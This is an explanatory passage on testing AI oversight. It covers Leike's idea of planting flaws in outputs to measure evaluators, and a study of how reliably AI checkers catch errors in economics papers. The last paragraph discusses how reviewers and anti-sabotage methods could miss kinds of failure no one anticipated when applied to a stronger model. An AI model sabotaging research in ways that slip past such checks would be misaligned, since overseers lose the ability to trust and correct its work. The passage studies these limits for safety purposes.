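The experimenter only has to know that the copy is worse than the original answer, not whether the original was right, and so can test evaluators on real tasks that have no answer key. Leike reported that in an earlier study, people found more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model, though the effect was still small.

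A member of Leike's audience objected that evaluators might learn to notice signs of tampering instead of the flaws. Leike agreed that the flaws should look natural and that this could be difficult. He also wanted the model that inserts the flaws to be as strong as the assistant that helps find them.

AI checkers have become very good at finding known kinds of error. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) classified the errors that can occur in economics papers about the effects of government policies and measured what share of them AI checkers detect. Early reasoning models found about 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99% in papers with a single error. The checkers did worse on papers with several errors, and their confidence was too poorly calibrated for people to know when they could skip reviewing a paper themselves.

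The 99% applies only to the kinds of error in their classification, which they don't claim is complete. If a fifth of real errors were of other kinds and the checker found half of those, it would detect about 89% of all errors. The difference could be much larger in alignment research, because the field is young and researchers have little experience of how its methods fail. Experimenters can test reviewers by hiding a known problem in a report, such as an overlap between training data and tests, but they can't plant a kind of failure that no one has thought of. A method against sabotage may fail in just such a way when applied to a stronger model.
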